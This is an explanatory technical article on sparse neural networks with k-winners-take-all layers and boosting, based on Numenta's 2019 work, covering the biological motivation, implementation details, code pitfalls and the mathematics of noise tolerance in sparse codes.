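# Sparse neural networks with k-winners-take-all activations and boosting: noise robustness and what the units represent

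## Where the idea came from and what is claimed for it

In a k-winners-take-all (or k-winners) layer of an artificial neural network, only the k most strongly driven units stay active for a given input, and the rest output zero. Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, built image and speech classifiers from such layers. They also left out many of the usual connections and added boosting, a rule that favours units that have won too rarely. The networks were about as accurate as conventional ones on clean data and lost less accuracy as noise increased. Both men worked at Numenta, a Californian company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded to work out how the neocortex functions and apply its principles to AI.

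### Units, activations and codes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter slides over the whole image, and each filter counts as one unit.

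Suppose five units compute the sums 2.0, 0.3, −1.1, 0.9 and −0.2. ReLU passes on 2.0, 0.3 and 0.9, while a k-winners layer with k = 2 passes on only the two largest, 2.0 and 0.9. ReLU's cutoff is always zero, so the number of active units varies with the input, whereas a k-winners layer fixes that number and lets the cutoff vary. The fraction of units that may be non-zero, here two in five, is the layer's activation density. Its weight density is the fraction of possible connections that exist.

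Activation density affects how many items a layer can tell apart. Take ten units that are each either on or off. In a local code, exactly one unit is on for each item, so the layer can tell ten items apart. In a dense code, any combination may occur, and the number is 1,024. In a sparse code with exactly three units on, it is 120. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) describes sparse codes as a trade-off: a local code has little capacity and cannot generalise from one item to a similar one, while a dense code has enormous capacity but suffers from cross-talk, since every neuron takes part in representing everything.

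The sparse code looks like a poor compromise with ten units, but not with a thousand. If twenty of the thousand are active, there are more than 10^41 possible patterns, and two patterns picked at random share on average only 2% of their active units.

### The cortex as a motive

Ahmad and Scheinkman drew on brain recordings that suggest few cortical neurons respond strongly at any one time. Conventional electrodes can bias such recordings because they detect neurons by their spikes and so tend to miss the quiet ones. To avoid this problem, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used a glass pipette that makes contact with a cell whether or not it fires. They played tones, sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds to awake rats. At any instant, fewer than 5% of neurons fired at a high rate (above 20 spikes per second),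 and half of the neurons they tested with tones did not change their firing in response to any tone.

In monkeys the share looks smaller still. Tang, Zhang and colleagues imaged about a thousand neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of two awake macaques while showing them 2,250 natural images (*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, 2018). On average, about 0.5% of the neurons responded to an image at more than half of their own peak response. The team then trained a decoder to identify each image from the responses. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, the decoder reached about half of its best accuracy, but it needed the strongest 30 to 40% to reach 99% of it. The weaker responses therefore carry information that a k-winners layer would discard.

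The share of cortical neurons that are active depends on the area, the species and the definition of "active". *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, a later Numenta paper by Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), puts it below 2% on average and extends this to areas that deal with language and abstract thought. But *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* cites 10 to 20% for the part of rodent cortex that processes input from the whiskers, counting every neuron that spikes at least once after a stimulus.

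Neurons that stay mostly silent and respond to one preferred pattern are only part of what the visual cortex contains. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the responses of individual macaque neurons and ran 1.2 million images through them. Some neurons responded strongly to only a few images. Others had a raised baseline and graded responses above and below it, with one visual feature exciting the neuron and a different one suppressing it. The study measured how many images drive one neuron, not how many neurons respond to one image, so it does not contradict the macaque imaging.

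Numenta also borrowed homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to regulate their own activity. *Intrinsic adaptive plasticity in mouse and human sensory neurons* describes two mechanisms. In synaptic scaling, a neuron strengthens or weakens all its synapses together. In the regulation of intrinsic excitability, it alters its ion channels so that the same input produces more or fewer spikes. According to *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, both excitatory and inhibitory cells adjust their excitability in this way. Boosting resembles this mechanism more than synaptic scaling because it changes how likely a unit is to win without changing the unit's weights.

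The likeness is limited, because boosting pushes every unit towards the same win rate, while cortical neurons fire at very different rates. Hromádka and colleagues found that about 16% of neurons in the rats' auditory cortex produced half of all spontaneous spikes. In *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks*, Slomowitz, Styr and colleagues (2015) found that cultured networks regulated the distribution of firing rates across the population after an increase in inhibition, which is compatible with some cells always firing far more than others. *A power law describes the magnitude of adaptation in neural populations* reports that populations in primary visual cortex do not even keep their average rate constant when the mix of stimuli changes. To keep it constant, their response to a stimulus would have to be inversely proportional to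 how often it appeared, an exponent of −1, but the measured exponents lay between −0.4 and −0.15.

At most, it seems, an engineer can learn from the cortex that a very capable perceptual system works with few strongly active neurons. That makes the design worth trying, but the biology does not establish what the sparseness is for. Spikes use energy, and Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that, because of energy limits alone, fewer than 1% of neurons should be substantially active at once. If saving energy is the reason for the sparseness, tolerance to noise may be a by-product or may come from something else entirely. Beyeler and colleagues also warn that sparse activity in a brain area does not show that the area uses a sparse-coding scheme. Only mathematics and experiments on classifiers with k-winners layers can settle whether such classifiers withstand noise.

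### From associative memory to a trainable layer

The engineering idea predates Numenta. Ahmad and Scheinkman trace it to Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory of 1988, a model of long-term memory that stores long binary words of, for example, a thousand bits. Kanerva scattered a limited number of storage locations through the huge space of possible addresses. To store a word, the memory writes it into every location whose address differs from the given address in fewer than a set number of bits. To read, it adds up the contents of all locations near the cue and takes a majority vote for each bit. A cue with some wrong bits still selects many of the same locations, so the memory can still retrieve the right word. This design already contains the outline of the later argument for noise tolerance, which relies on having many elements, few of which respond to any one cue, and on accepting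 inexact matches.

A year later Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa analysed the k-winners-take-all network itself, as a circuit that picks out the k largest of n numbers. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field instead trained a model to rebuild natural images from a few active elements at a time, without fixing how many. As Beyeler and colleagues recount, the elements came to resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, which did much to win acceptance for sparseness as a principle of learning. Makhzani and Frey then brought the hard limit into modern networks with their k-sparse autoencoder (2013), which learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer that keeps only the k largest activations. In their work on winner-take-all autoencoders (2015), they noted the practical problem that a few units can come to dominate while the rest hardly ever win.

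Numenta had encountered the same problem in its spatial pooler, an unsupervised algorithm with binary units, and used boosting to address it. A typical spatial pooler layer has about 2,048 columns, of which about 40 are active at a time. The 2019 paper applied both the competition and the boosting to ordinary networks with real-valued activations, trained by gradient descent on labelled examples, and combined them with sparse weights. The k-winners layer replaces ReLU. Numenta also maintains a PyTorch library that aims to replicate these layers.

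### What Numenta did with it

Ahmad and Scheinkman mentioned speed as a possible added benefit, but their sparse networks ran no faster than the dense ones because the software of the time could not exploit the zeros. Two years later, Hunter and colleagues focused mainly on speed. They reasoned that if one in ten weights and one in ten activations are non-zero, only one product in a hundred needs computing. Ordinary processors achieve little of this saving because the non-zero entries are irregularly placed and, for activations, change position with every input. In their tests of matrix multiplication on a standard processor, making one matrix 96% zeros roughly doubled the speed, but making both matrices that sparse gave no speedup. Forcing the non-zero entries into regular blocks raised the speedup for two sparse matrices to almost six times, compared with the 625 times that the arithmetic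 allows.

Hunter and colleagues' solution, Complementary Sparsity, is to choose the patterns of zeros so that several sparse weight matrices can be overlaid without any two non-zero entries sharing a position. The hardware treats the overlay as one dense matrix, multiplies it by the incoming activations and then sorts the products into separate sums. On a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, this ran 110 times faster than an optimised dense version. They list four contributions, which concern the technique, its speed and its use of hardware, and none of which concerns noise.

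The company has kept to that course. In May 2024 Numenta launched version 2.0 of a platform for running large language models on ordinary processors, and advertised its performance, privacy and ease of deployment. In January 2025 it turned its Thousand Brains Project into a separate nonprofit, which is to build a different kind of AI that learns through movement and sensing. Numenta itself kept the business of making Transformers, the networks behind language models, faster and cheaper to run. It did not mention robustness to noise in either announcement. Hawkins also left it out when he outlined the nonprofit's principles and plans for 2026 in the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), where he listed continuous learning, low power use and small amounts of training data. Much of the evidence on robustness therefore has to come from the original paper and from people outside Numenta.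 These omissions don't count against the 2019 result, since a company may drop a true finding because customers pay for speed.

### Robust to what?

"Robust" can refer to several properties, and a network may have some without having others. Ahmad and Scheinkman tested robustness to random input noise, which they generated independently of the network. They turned randomly chosen pixels of an image nearly white, or blended white noise into a recording, and counted how often the network still gave the right answer. A network is robust in this sense if its accuracy, averaged over many draws of the noise, falls slowly as the noise increases.

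An attacker chooses a worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation to make a particular network fail, within a limit on the perturbation's size. It can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. For example, a unit might sum 784 pixels (the number in a 28-by-28 image) with weights of equal size w, while each pixel changes by a small amount ε, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about √784 × εw, or 28εw. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels and the sum shifts by 784εw, which is 28 times as much. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail under attack. The 2019 paper reports no experiments on attacks and only cites theoretical work by others on simple linear networks with sparse weights.

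When weights are damaged, the input is clean but the network itself is faulty, for example because a memory error has changed some of its connections. Sparse weights do not test robustness to this kind of damage. Before training, Ahmad and Scheinkman decided which connections would exist, so the network learned to work without the missing ones. Training did not adjust it for the loss of a connection that breaks later.

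### What a unit stands for

How a layer divides its work among units affects how easily people can understand the network, as well as how it handles noise. People who study the inside of a trained network want to know what each unit responds to. A polysemantic unit makes this difficult because it responds to several unrelated features, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. When it is active, an observer cannot tell from that unit alone which feature the network has detected. Switching the unit off to remove one feature also damages the others.

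Sparse activity does not guarantee that a unit means something specific. In the code with three of ten units on, every unit takes part in 36 of the 120 patterns, and the 36 items need not have anything in common. Only the local code ties each unit to a single item. Boosting makes a specific meaning even less certain, because it changes which units win, and hence which inputs they learn from, for reasons unrelated to what the inputs contain.

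### The claims

Ahmad and Scheinkman argue that among long vectors with few non-zero entries, a corrupted copy of a pattern stays close to the original, while an unrelated pattern rarely comes close by chance. They also claim, based on experiments, that networks with k-winners layers and sparse weights withstand random input noise better than dense networks of similar accuracy. The theoretical argument assumes that patterns are spread evenly over the whole layer. If a few units win for most inputs, the layer behaves like a much smaller one. Boosting is meant to prevent this by keeping all units in use, which should preserve the robustness that the theory predicts.

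Each of these claims could be true without the others. The codes may tolerate noise as the mathematics predicts, while the networks' scores have some other cause. Boosting may keep every unit in use without improving accuracy under noise.

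## How the layer works, step by step

Ahmad and Scheinkman first tried their layers on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In the larger of their two sparse networks for this task, two convolutional layers turn the image into 1,024 numbers. These feed into a hidden layer of 700 units, and an ordinary output layer converts the hidden activations into a probability for each of the ten digits. The hidden layer keeps 100 winners, so n is 700, k is 100 and the activation density is 14.3%. The algorithm is easiest to follow in this hidden layer, which contains every part of the design.

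### Sparse weights and the sum

Each hidden unit connects to only 307 of the 1,024 inputs (30%). The program chooses these inputs at random for each unit before training, and the selection does not change afterward. The unit computes its sum from these inputs alone, and training adjusts their weights as in any other network.

A sum of 307 random terms varies less than a sum of 1,024, so a sparsely connected unit needs larger starting weights to give sums of the usual size. Numenta's *Source code for nupic.torch.modules.sparse_weights* (2019) includes a function that draws these weights from between −1/√m and 1/√m for a unit with m connections. The limits are ±0.057 with 307 connections and ±0.031 with all 1,024.

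Fixed sparse weights differ from DropConnect, a training technique that also sets random weights to zero. According to a participant in the forum discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman, DropConnect draws a new random set at each training step and uses all the weights afterwards. The finished network is therefore dense, whereas Numenta's design leaves out the same connections during and after training. A Numenta developer in the same discussion called the random choice of connections "far from optimal" and said that the team was working on connections that grow or decay during training.

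The released code differs slightly from this description. It stores the full matrix of 700 by 1,024 weights, and each training step changes all of them, including those for connections that should be missing. A separate function sets these weights back to zero, and Numenta suggests calling it after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Between calls, the missing connections have small weights that affect the sums. Keeping them at zero throughout training requires calling the function after every step.

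### Selection and learning

Without boosting, the layer passes on the 100 largest of the 700 sums, whatever their sign. If only 80 sums are positive, it also passes on the 20 negative sums closest to zero as negative activations, which a ReLU layer never does. Numenta's code has an option that applies ReLU before the selection, but it is off by default.

Training uses gradient descent, which requires calculating how the error at the output would change if each sum changed slightly. This calculation runs backwards through the network, multiplying the error signal at each layer by that layer's derivative. In a k-winners layer, the derivative is 1 for a winner, because its output equals its sum, and 0 for a loser, because its output stays at zero when its sum changes slightly. The error signal therefore passes unchanged through the 100 winners and stops at the other 600 units, whose weights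 get no update from that image.

Ahmad says the layer should behave just like ReLU, with a gradient of 1 for the winners and 0 for all other units. The incoming error signal is multiplied by this gradient, so it passes through the winners unchanged. He was replying to a reader who had rebuilt the layer and took Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper to mean that only the sign of the error signal passes through a winner. When that reader tried overriding the gradients, accuracy on clean digits fell from 94.4% to 77% at best.

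Since only winners learn, an early advantage can last. A unit that happens to start with large sums wins often and gets many chances to adjust its weights, while a unit that never wins keeps its initial weights. Makhzani and Frey had noted that a few units can come to dominate this way. For example, in *Deep neural networks need boosting*, a programmer describes training a network to reproduce 16-by-16 images of Unicode characters through a layer of 1,000 units, of which the strongest 2% stayed active. Many units never switched on, even after he fixed an error in his training data.

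### Boosting

Boosting requires a record of how often each unit wins. The layer keeps a duty cycle d for every unit and updates it after each input:

d(t) = (1 − α) · d(t − 1) + α · [unit won]

The bracket is 1 if the unit was among the winners and 0 otherwise. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older results lose weight in the average. With α = 0.01, each update moves the duty cycle one hundredth of the way towards 1 if the unit won, or towards 0 if it lost.

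From the duty cycle the layer computes a boost factor for the unit:

b = exp(β(k/n − d))

The target duty cycle k/n is the win rate each unit would have if all units won equally often. A unit at the target has a boost factor of 1. The factor is above 1 for units that win less often than the target and below 1 for units that win more often. The boost strength β determines how steeply the factor changes with the win rate, and if β is zero, every factor is 1.

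The layer multiplies each unit's sum by that unit's factor and picks the k units with the largest products. It then passes on the winners' original sums, not the products. *nupic.tensorflow.layers*, Numenta's documentation for a second version of the code, states this explicitly. A weakly driven unit that wins through boosting therefore still sends a weak signal to the next layer, and the gradient through each winner stays at 1.

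Here is one selection among six units with k = 2 and β = 1.5, which makes the target duty cycle 0.33.

| Unit | Sum | Duty cycle | Boost factor | Boosted value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0 |
| E | −0.3 | 0.15 | 1.32 | −0.40 | 0 |
| F | −0.9 | 0.25 | 1.13 | −1.02 | 0 |

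Without boosting, A and B would win. Boosting ranks C first because it has won only 10% of the time, so A and C win instead. C outputs its original value of 1.2, not the boosted 1.70. The layer then updates the duty cycles. With α = 0.01, A rises from 0.70 to 0.703 and C from 0.10 to 0.109, while B falls from 0.60 to 0.594. If the same input were repeated, C's advantage would shrink slightly each time.

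Numenta took the exponential rule from its spatial pooler, where it had replaced an earlier one. Yuwei, in *Introduce new spatial pooler boosting rule (breaking change)*, explains that the old factors were never below 1, so the rule could boost weak columns (the spatial pooler's units) but not suppress strong ones. It also worked in discrete steps, which often made the algorithm unstable. The new rule is continuous and can also suppress strong columns. Numenta later reused it in a recurrent network for predicting sequences. *Long Distance Relationships without Time Travel* (2019) gives efficiency as the motive, because a sparse network can settle into using only a small fraction of a layer's capacity.

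### How strong the boost is

In the 700-unit layer with β = 1.5, a unit that never wins has a boost factor of exp(1.5 × 0.143), or about 1.24. The factor is 0.81 for a unit that wins twice as often as the target and 0.28 for one that wins every time. The rule therefore holds back the most dominant units far more than it helps those that never win. A unit that never wins needs a sum at least 81% as large to displace a unit that is on target, but only 22% as large to displace one that always wins.

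The spatial pooler uses much stronger boosting. With β = 100 and a target of 2%, a column that never wins has a boost factor of about 7.4, and one that wins twice as often as it should has a factor of about 0.14. The first factor is about 55 times the second, compared with about 1.5 times in the 700-unit layer. A column that won every time would have a factor of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, so no column could keep winning every time. Boosting in the spatial pooler can therefore force nearly equal use of the columns whatever the inputs look like. In the classifiers, it mostly affects which unit wins when the units are nearly tied, though it also has a strong effect on units that win most of the time. Evidence about the effects of boosting in one system therefore does not apply directly to the other.

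The boost factor is largest for a silent unit, whose duty cycle is zero. This maximum is exp(βk/n), which falls as the layer becomes sparser. Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparsest speech network keeps 100 of 1,500 hidden units, so with β = 1.5 a silent unit gets a factor of only 1.11. *mnist sp report*, a description of one programmer's own spatial pooler, notes that the exponential curve meets the axis and instead uses a logarithmic function, which grows without limit as the duty cycle approaches zero.

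The target duty cycle, k/n, has no effect on which units win. It multiplies every unit's value by the same positive factor, exp(βk/n), which leaves their order unchanged. The ratio of unit i's boost factor to unit j's is exp(β(dⱼ − dᵢ)), which depends only on the difference between their duty cycles. The target only sets the duty cycle at which the boost factor equals 1. For the same reason, starting all duty cycles at zero or at k/n makes no difference to the selection.

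### Convolutional layers

In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of outputs, one for each position in the image. Ahmad and Scheinkman placed the k-winners step after max-pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the MNIST network, the first layer then has 32 filters with 12 by 12 positions each, or 4,608 outputs, and keeps about 400 of them. The second has 64 filters with 4 by 4 positions each, or 1,024 outputs, and keeps about 300. Each layer selects its winners from all filters and positions together, so a filter may have several winning outputs for one image and none for another. Numenta's *Source code for nupic.torch.modules.k_winners* (2019) also offers a local version, which selects winners from among the filters separately at each position.

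A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the layer keeps one duty cycle per filter and not one per output. The duty cycle is the average share of positions at which the filter wins, and it can be low even for a filter that contributes to every image. Suppose a filter in the second layer detects a stroke that occurs exactly once in every digit. It wins at one of its 16 positions in each image, which gives a duty cycle of 6% against a target of 29%. The rule treats the filter as underused and gives it a boost factor of about 1.4. A filter that responds to something widespread, such as empty background, can look overused.

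The convolutional filters in the 2019 experiments had dense weights. Ahmad and Scheinkman found that making these weights sparse did not affect the results, and suspected this was because the filters were so small (5 by 5 pixels).

### From training to use

Ahmad and Scheinkman raised k by 50% at inference, when the trained network classifies new inputs, because this gave slightly better accuracy. The hidden layer then has 150 winners instead of 100, which raises its activation density from 14.3% to 21.4%. The density of the second convolutional layer rises from 29% to 44%. More units were therefore active in the noise tests than during training.

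Boosting also continues at inference. In the code, the duty cycles stop changing when training ends, but the selection step still uses them and the current β. The network saves both with its weights. Two networks with identical weights can therefore pick different winners for the same image if their units won at different rates during training. Keeping boosting on is reasonable because the next layer learned from winners chosen with boosting, and turning it off would give that layer somewhat different winners.

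How much boosting remains by then depends on whether β decays during training, which the formulas don't show. Numenta provides a function that multiplies β by a constant at each epoch, 0.9 by default, but the training script has to call it. Otherwise, β keeps its initial value. If β starts at 1.5, the function reduces it to about 0.52 after 10 epochs and 0.18 after 20. A silent unit's boost factor falls from 1.24 to 1.08 and then to 1.03. The ratio of the factor for a unit that never wins to the factor for one that always wins falls from 4.5 to 1.7 and then to 1.2. After 20 epochs, boosting changes the outcome only between units with similar sums, so most of its influence on which units learn comes early in training.

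### The missing α

Several people who tried to rebuild the layer from the paper could find neither the value of α nor the duty cycle's starting value. In the forum discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman, one of them asked about both and received the reply "We start with 1000." He then asked, in the discussion of Ahmad and Scheinkman, how a quantity between 0 and 1 could begin at 1,000, and another participant suggested that he was confusing the duty cycle with the size of the averaging window. A different reader of Ahmad and Scheinkman had the same difficulty and got a clearer answer from the developers. Duty cycles start at zero, and the code updates them with this formula:

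duty cycle = (duty cycle × (period − batch size) + new value) / period

The period is 1,000 samples by default. The batch size is the number of images the network processes before each weight adjustment, and the new value is the number of those images for which the unit won. This rule agrees with the paper's formula if the bracket in that formula stands for the unit's win rate over the batch, although the reader who asked about α thought the rule was an older algorithm that did not match the paper. Dividing through by the period then gives α as the batch size divided by the period. With the default period, α is 0.004 for batches of 4 and 0.064 for batches of 64, so the paper could not have given a single value for α without also fixing the batch size.

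The weight of older samples shrinks gradually but never reaches zero, so the period is not strictly a window. After another 1,000 images in batches of 4, the old average still has a weight of about 37%.

The starting duty cycle doesn't matter as long as it is the same for all units. Equal values have no effect on the first selection, and the first update erases them. During the first 1,000 samples, the code uses the number of samples so far as the period, so the first batch multiplies the old duty cycle by zero.

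### Where implementations go wrong

When a unit's sum is negative, boosting lowers it if the unit is underused and raises it if the unit is overused. In the six-unit example, E had a duty cycle below target, and its factor of 1.32 moved its sum from −0.3 to −0.40, further from winning. An overused unit with the same sum would have moved up towards zero. Boost factors are positive, so they cannot change a sum's sign. Boosting can therefore help a unit with a small positive sum to win, but it cannot lift a unit with a negative sum above one with a positive sum.

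The released code makes this slightly worse. It counts a win only if the unit's output is above zero, so a unit that wins with a negative sum is counted as idle. Its boost factor then rises, which makes its negative sums even more negative. If about half the sums in a layer are positive, the top 14% will all be positive and the fault has no effect. The problem is more likely in layers that keep a large share of their units, or where most sums are negative. Applying ReLU first stops boosting from lowering the sums, since multiplying zero leaves it at zero, but it does not help the unit win.

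A second fault appears when the batch is larger than the period. The update multiplies the old average by the period minus the batch size, which is then negative. With a period of 1,000 and batches of 1,200, the old average has a weight of −0.2, and the duty cycle swings above and below the true win rate before it settles. With batches above 2,000, it never settles. For a unit that wins 14.3% of the time, batches of 2,500 give duty cycles of 0.36, −0.18, 0.63 and −0.58 after the first four batches, and the swings keep growing. A frequency can't be negative, but the code still turns the negative duty cycle into a boost factor, so it alternately favours and penalises the unit. Large batches are common on modern hardware, and the code shown in the library's documentation does not check for this. Setting the period well above the batch size avoids the problem.

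Duty cycles are also erratic at the start. After a first batch of four images, a unit can have won only zero to four times. If each unit's true win rate were 14.3% and its wins were independent, 54% of the units would not have won yet and would get a boost factor of 1.24. A unit with one win would get 0.85. These chance differences influence which units learn first. One reader of Ahmad and Scheinkman's paper simulated the code's update in batches of 32 and found that it started erratically and gave some units a large advantage. He proposed using a fixed α for the first 1,000 samples.

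The size of that advantage depends on β. In his simulation, the unit fired 2% of the time at first, and a single win in the first batch would raise its duty cycle from 0 to 3.1%. This lowers its boost factor by only about 5% with β = 1.5, but would lower it 23-fold with the spatial pooler's β = 100. The noise also declines quickly in the 700-unit layer. After 1,000 images, chance alone typically shifts a duty cycle by about one percentage point, which changes the boost factor by less than 2% with β = 1.5.

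Ahmad and Scheinkman used minibatches of about four images for the first epoch only, so that the duty cycles would update often and settle. All images in a batch share the same boost factors, so a unit that has started to win too often can win 64 times in a batch of 64 before the rule adjusts its boost factor, but only four times in a batch of four. With batches of four, the first pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images contains 15,000 adjustments, compared with 938 for batches of 64. Small batches shorten the delay but do not make the first duty cycle estimates more accurate, since accuracy depends on how many images the network has seen.

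Finally, the published model classes are not the networks of the 2019 experiments, although their documentation describes them as the paper's. Numenta (2019) changed several settings in the MNIST model:

| Setting | 2019 paper | Later model class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation density, convolutional layers | 8.7% and 29.3% | 10% and 20% |
| Activation density, hidden layer | 14.3% | 20% |
| Weight density, convolutional layers | 100% | 60% and 45% |
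| Weight density, hidden layer | 30% | 20% |
| Initial β | 1.0 or 1.5 | 1.5 |
| k at inference | raised by 50% | unchanged |

The later class also multiplies β by 0.85 each epoch, so a starting value of 1.5 falls to 0.30 after 10 epochs and 0.06 after 20. In the speech model, the k-winners step now comes before max-pooling, which changes the density of the next layer's input because a pooled output is non-zero whenever its block contains at least one positive winner. An earlier printout of the speech model in *Model Playground* has the original order and the 50% increase at inference. Anyone who uses the later classes to check the 2019 results is therefore testing a related design with the same name.

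## Why sparse codes should tolerate noise

A unit that has learned a pattern should respond to damaged copies of it but not to unrelated patterns. Ahmad and Scheinkman study when both are possible by reducing each pattern to a list of bits, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one. The overlap of two patterns is the number of positions where both have a 1, and two patterns match if their overlap reaches a threshold θ. Lowering θ lets the unit match more heavily damaged copies but also causes more false matches with unrelated patterns. They argue that false matches are so rare in long, sparse patterns that θ can be low.

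### Counting false matches

Suppose the stored pattern has s active bits among n, and a random second pattern has a active bits. The second pattern can take C(n, a) forms, where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. To overlap the stored pattern in exactly b positions, it must take b of the s stored bits and its other a − b bits from the n − s remaining positions. The chance of a false match is therefore

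P = [sum over b from θ upwards of C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b)] / C(n, a)

With four active bits in each pattern, θ = 2 and n = 20, the second pattern has 4,845 possible forms. Of these, 6 × 120 = 720 share two bits with the stored pattern, 4 × 16 = 64 share three, and one shares all four. The chance of a false match is therefore 785 in 4,845, or 0.16. It falls to 27,745 in 3,921,225, or 0.007, at n = 100, and to 0.0018 at n = 200. A copy that has lost two of its four bits still matches at any n, so longer patterns reduce false matches without reducing tolerance to damage.

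The formula comes from earlier work on biological neurons. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, also consider the opposite error, in which a damaged copy of a stored pattern fails to match. This error cannot occur if the damage removes at most s − θ of the stored bits. A unit does not need to store the whole pattern. In one of their examples, 300 of 10,000 cells are active, and a neuron samples 30 of those 300 with θ = 12. If noise silences 60 of the 300, the neuron loses six of its 30 inputs on average. It would miss the pattern only if it lost at least 19, and the chance of that is below one in ten million.

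### Simulations with binary and real-valued vectors

In their simulation, Ahmad and Scheinkman stored a pattern with 24 active bits and set θ to 12, so that a copy could lose half its active bits and still match. They compared it with many random patterns, varying n and the number of active bits in the random patterns. The rate of false matches fell steeply as n grew when the random patterns were sparse, in agreement with the formula, but stayed high at every n when half their bits were active.

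Units in a trained network have graded activations and weights. A zero in either vector still adds nothing to the unit's sum, so the formula gives the probability that a certain number of terms are non-zero, but whether those terms add up to θ depends on their sizes. Ahmad and Scheinkman found no closed formula for the probability of reaching θ, so they simulated it, using 32 non-zero weights drawn uniformly between −1/32 and 1/32 and non-zero inputs between 0 and 2/32. They set θ to half the expected dot product of the weight vector with itself, or 0.0052. For sparse inputs, false matches again fell steeply as n increased.

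They then multiplied the inputs by a scale factor S, with n fixed at 1,000, and false matches became much more common. At S = 1, the largest possible product of one weight and one input is 0.00195, so a false match needs at least three shared components. Once S exceeds about 2.7, a single shared component can be enough to reach θ and produce a false match. Ahmad and Scheinkman conclude that the binary result carries over only if the two vectors have similar scales.

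A k-winners layer partly avoids this problem because it has no fixed threshold. Doubling every input doubles every sum, apart from the constants, so the same units win. A few very large inputs or weights can still determine which units win by themselves.

### Is the fall exponential?

With a fixed number of active bits, the chance of a false match falls more slowly than exponentially as n grows. Ahmad and Scheinkman write that it falls exponentially, and Ahmad and Hawkins that it falls faster than exponentially, but neither is right in this case. In the four-bit example the chance is roughly 72/n², so doubling n divides it by four. An exponential fall would divide it by the same factor for every 100 positions added, but the chance falls by a factor of 4.0 between n = 100 and n = 200 and only 2.2 between 200 and 300. For n = 1,024, *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their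 Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives one in 14,587, or about 0.00007. An exponential that matched the values at n = 100 and n = 200 would have reached 0.00000002.

In general, the chance of a false match falls roughly as n to the power −θ. With θ = 12, each doubling of n makes false matches about 4,000 times rarer, which is steep enough to look exponential on a plot.

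A larger difficulty is the advice that Ahmad and Scheinkman draw from the formula. They say that at a fixed sparsity level, one can avoid extra false matches simply by increasing n. Whether that works depends on what else grows with n, as the formula shows when applied to one of the settings in the 2015 paper:

| Change | n | Stored bits | Active bits in comparison pattern | θ | Chance of a false match |
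|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,024 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Only n doubles | 2,048 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Comparison pattern keeps its active fraction | 2,048 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Everything doubles | 2,048 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |

If n alone doubles, the patterns also become sparser, and the chance falls a thousandfold. If the comparison pattern instead keeps its active fraction while the unit still stores 20 bits, the chance rises slightly and levels off near 10⁻¹², because each of the 20 stored positions is active about 2% of the time regardless of the pattern's length. Similarly, the dense line in the simulation is flat because its comparison pattern always has half its bits active and its stored pattern stays at 24 bits.

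The chance falls exponentially when the stored bits and θ grow along with n. Squaring the starting chance gives about 10⁻²⁶, close to the value in the last row. The number of bits a unit compares therefore matters most, and Ahmad and Hawkins correctly report that errors fall exponentially with the number of synapses. According to the formula, widening a layer at constant activation density helps little unless the units reading that layer also get more connections.

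The density also has to be low. If 3.2% of a wide layer is active, a unit that stores 24 bits with θ = 12 has about a 2 × 10⁻¹² chance of a false match. The hidden units of the MNIST network take input from a much denser layer, with 29.3% active in training and 44% at inference. The same 24-bit unit would match 2.6% of random patterns at the training density and about a third at the inference density.

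The hidden units have 307 connections, not 24, and could do far better than this, but much of the improvement would come from the extra connections. The formula is at best an analogy for these units, because the unit in the theory connects only to active bits of the pattern it should recognise, while a hidden unit has random connections and some negative weights.

### The dense comparison depends on the threshold

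When half of all bits are active, a random pattern covers 12 of the 24 stored bits on average. The simulation's threshold θ is also 12, so the false-match rate of about 58% follows from that choice. Raising θ to 18 would lower the rate to 1.1%, and raising it to 20 would lower it to 0.08%. The line would still be flat, but much lower.

A unit can also recognize dense patterns reliably despite noise if it reads all their bits. Two random patterns of 1,000 bits, with 500 active in each, overlap in 250 positions on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. If θ is 375, the chance of a false match is below 10⁻⁵⁷, yet a copy in which a quarter of the active bits have moved still matches. Ahmad and Hawkins therefore go too far when they say that robust recognition is impossible with a dense representation, though it is impossible for a unit that reads only a couple of dozen bits and accepts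 a match on half of them.

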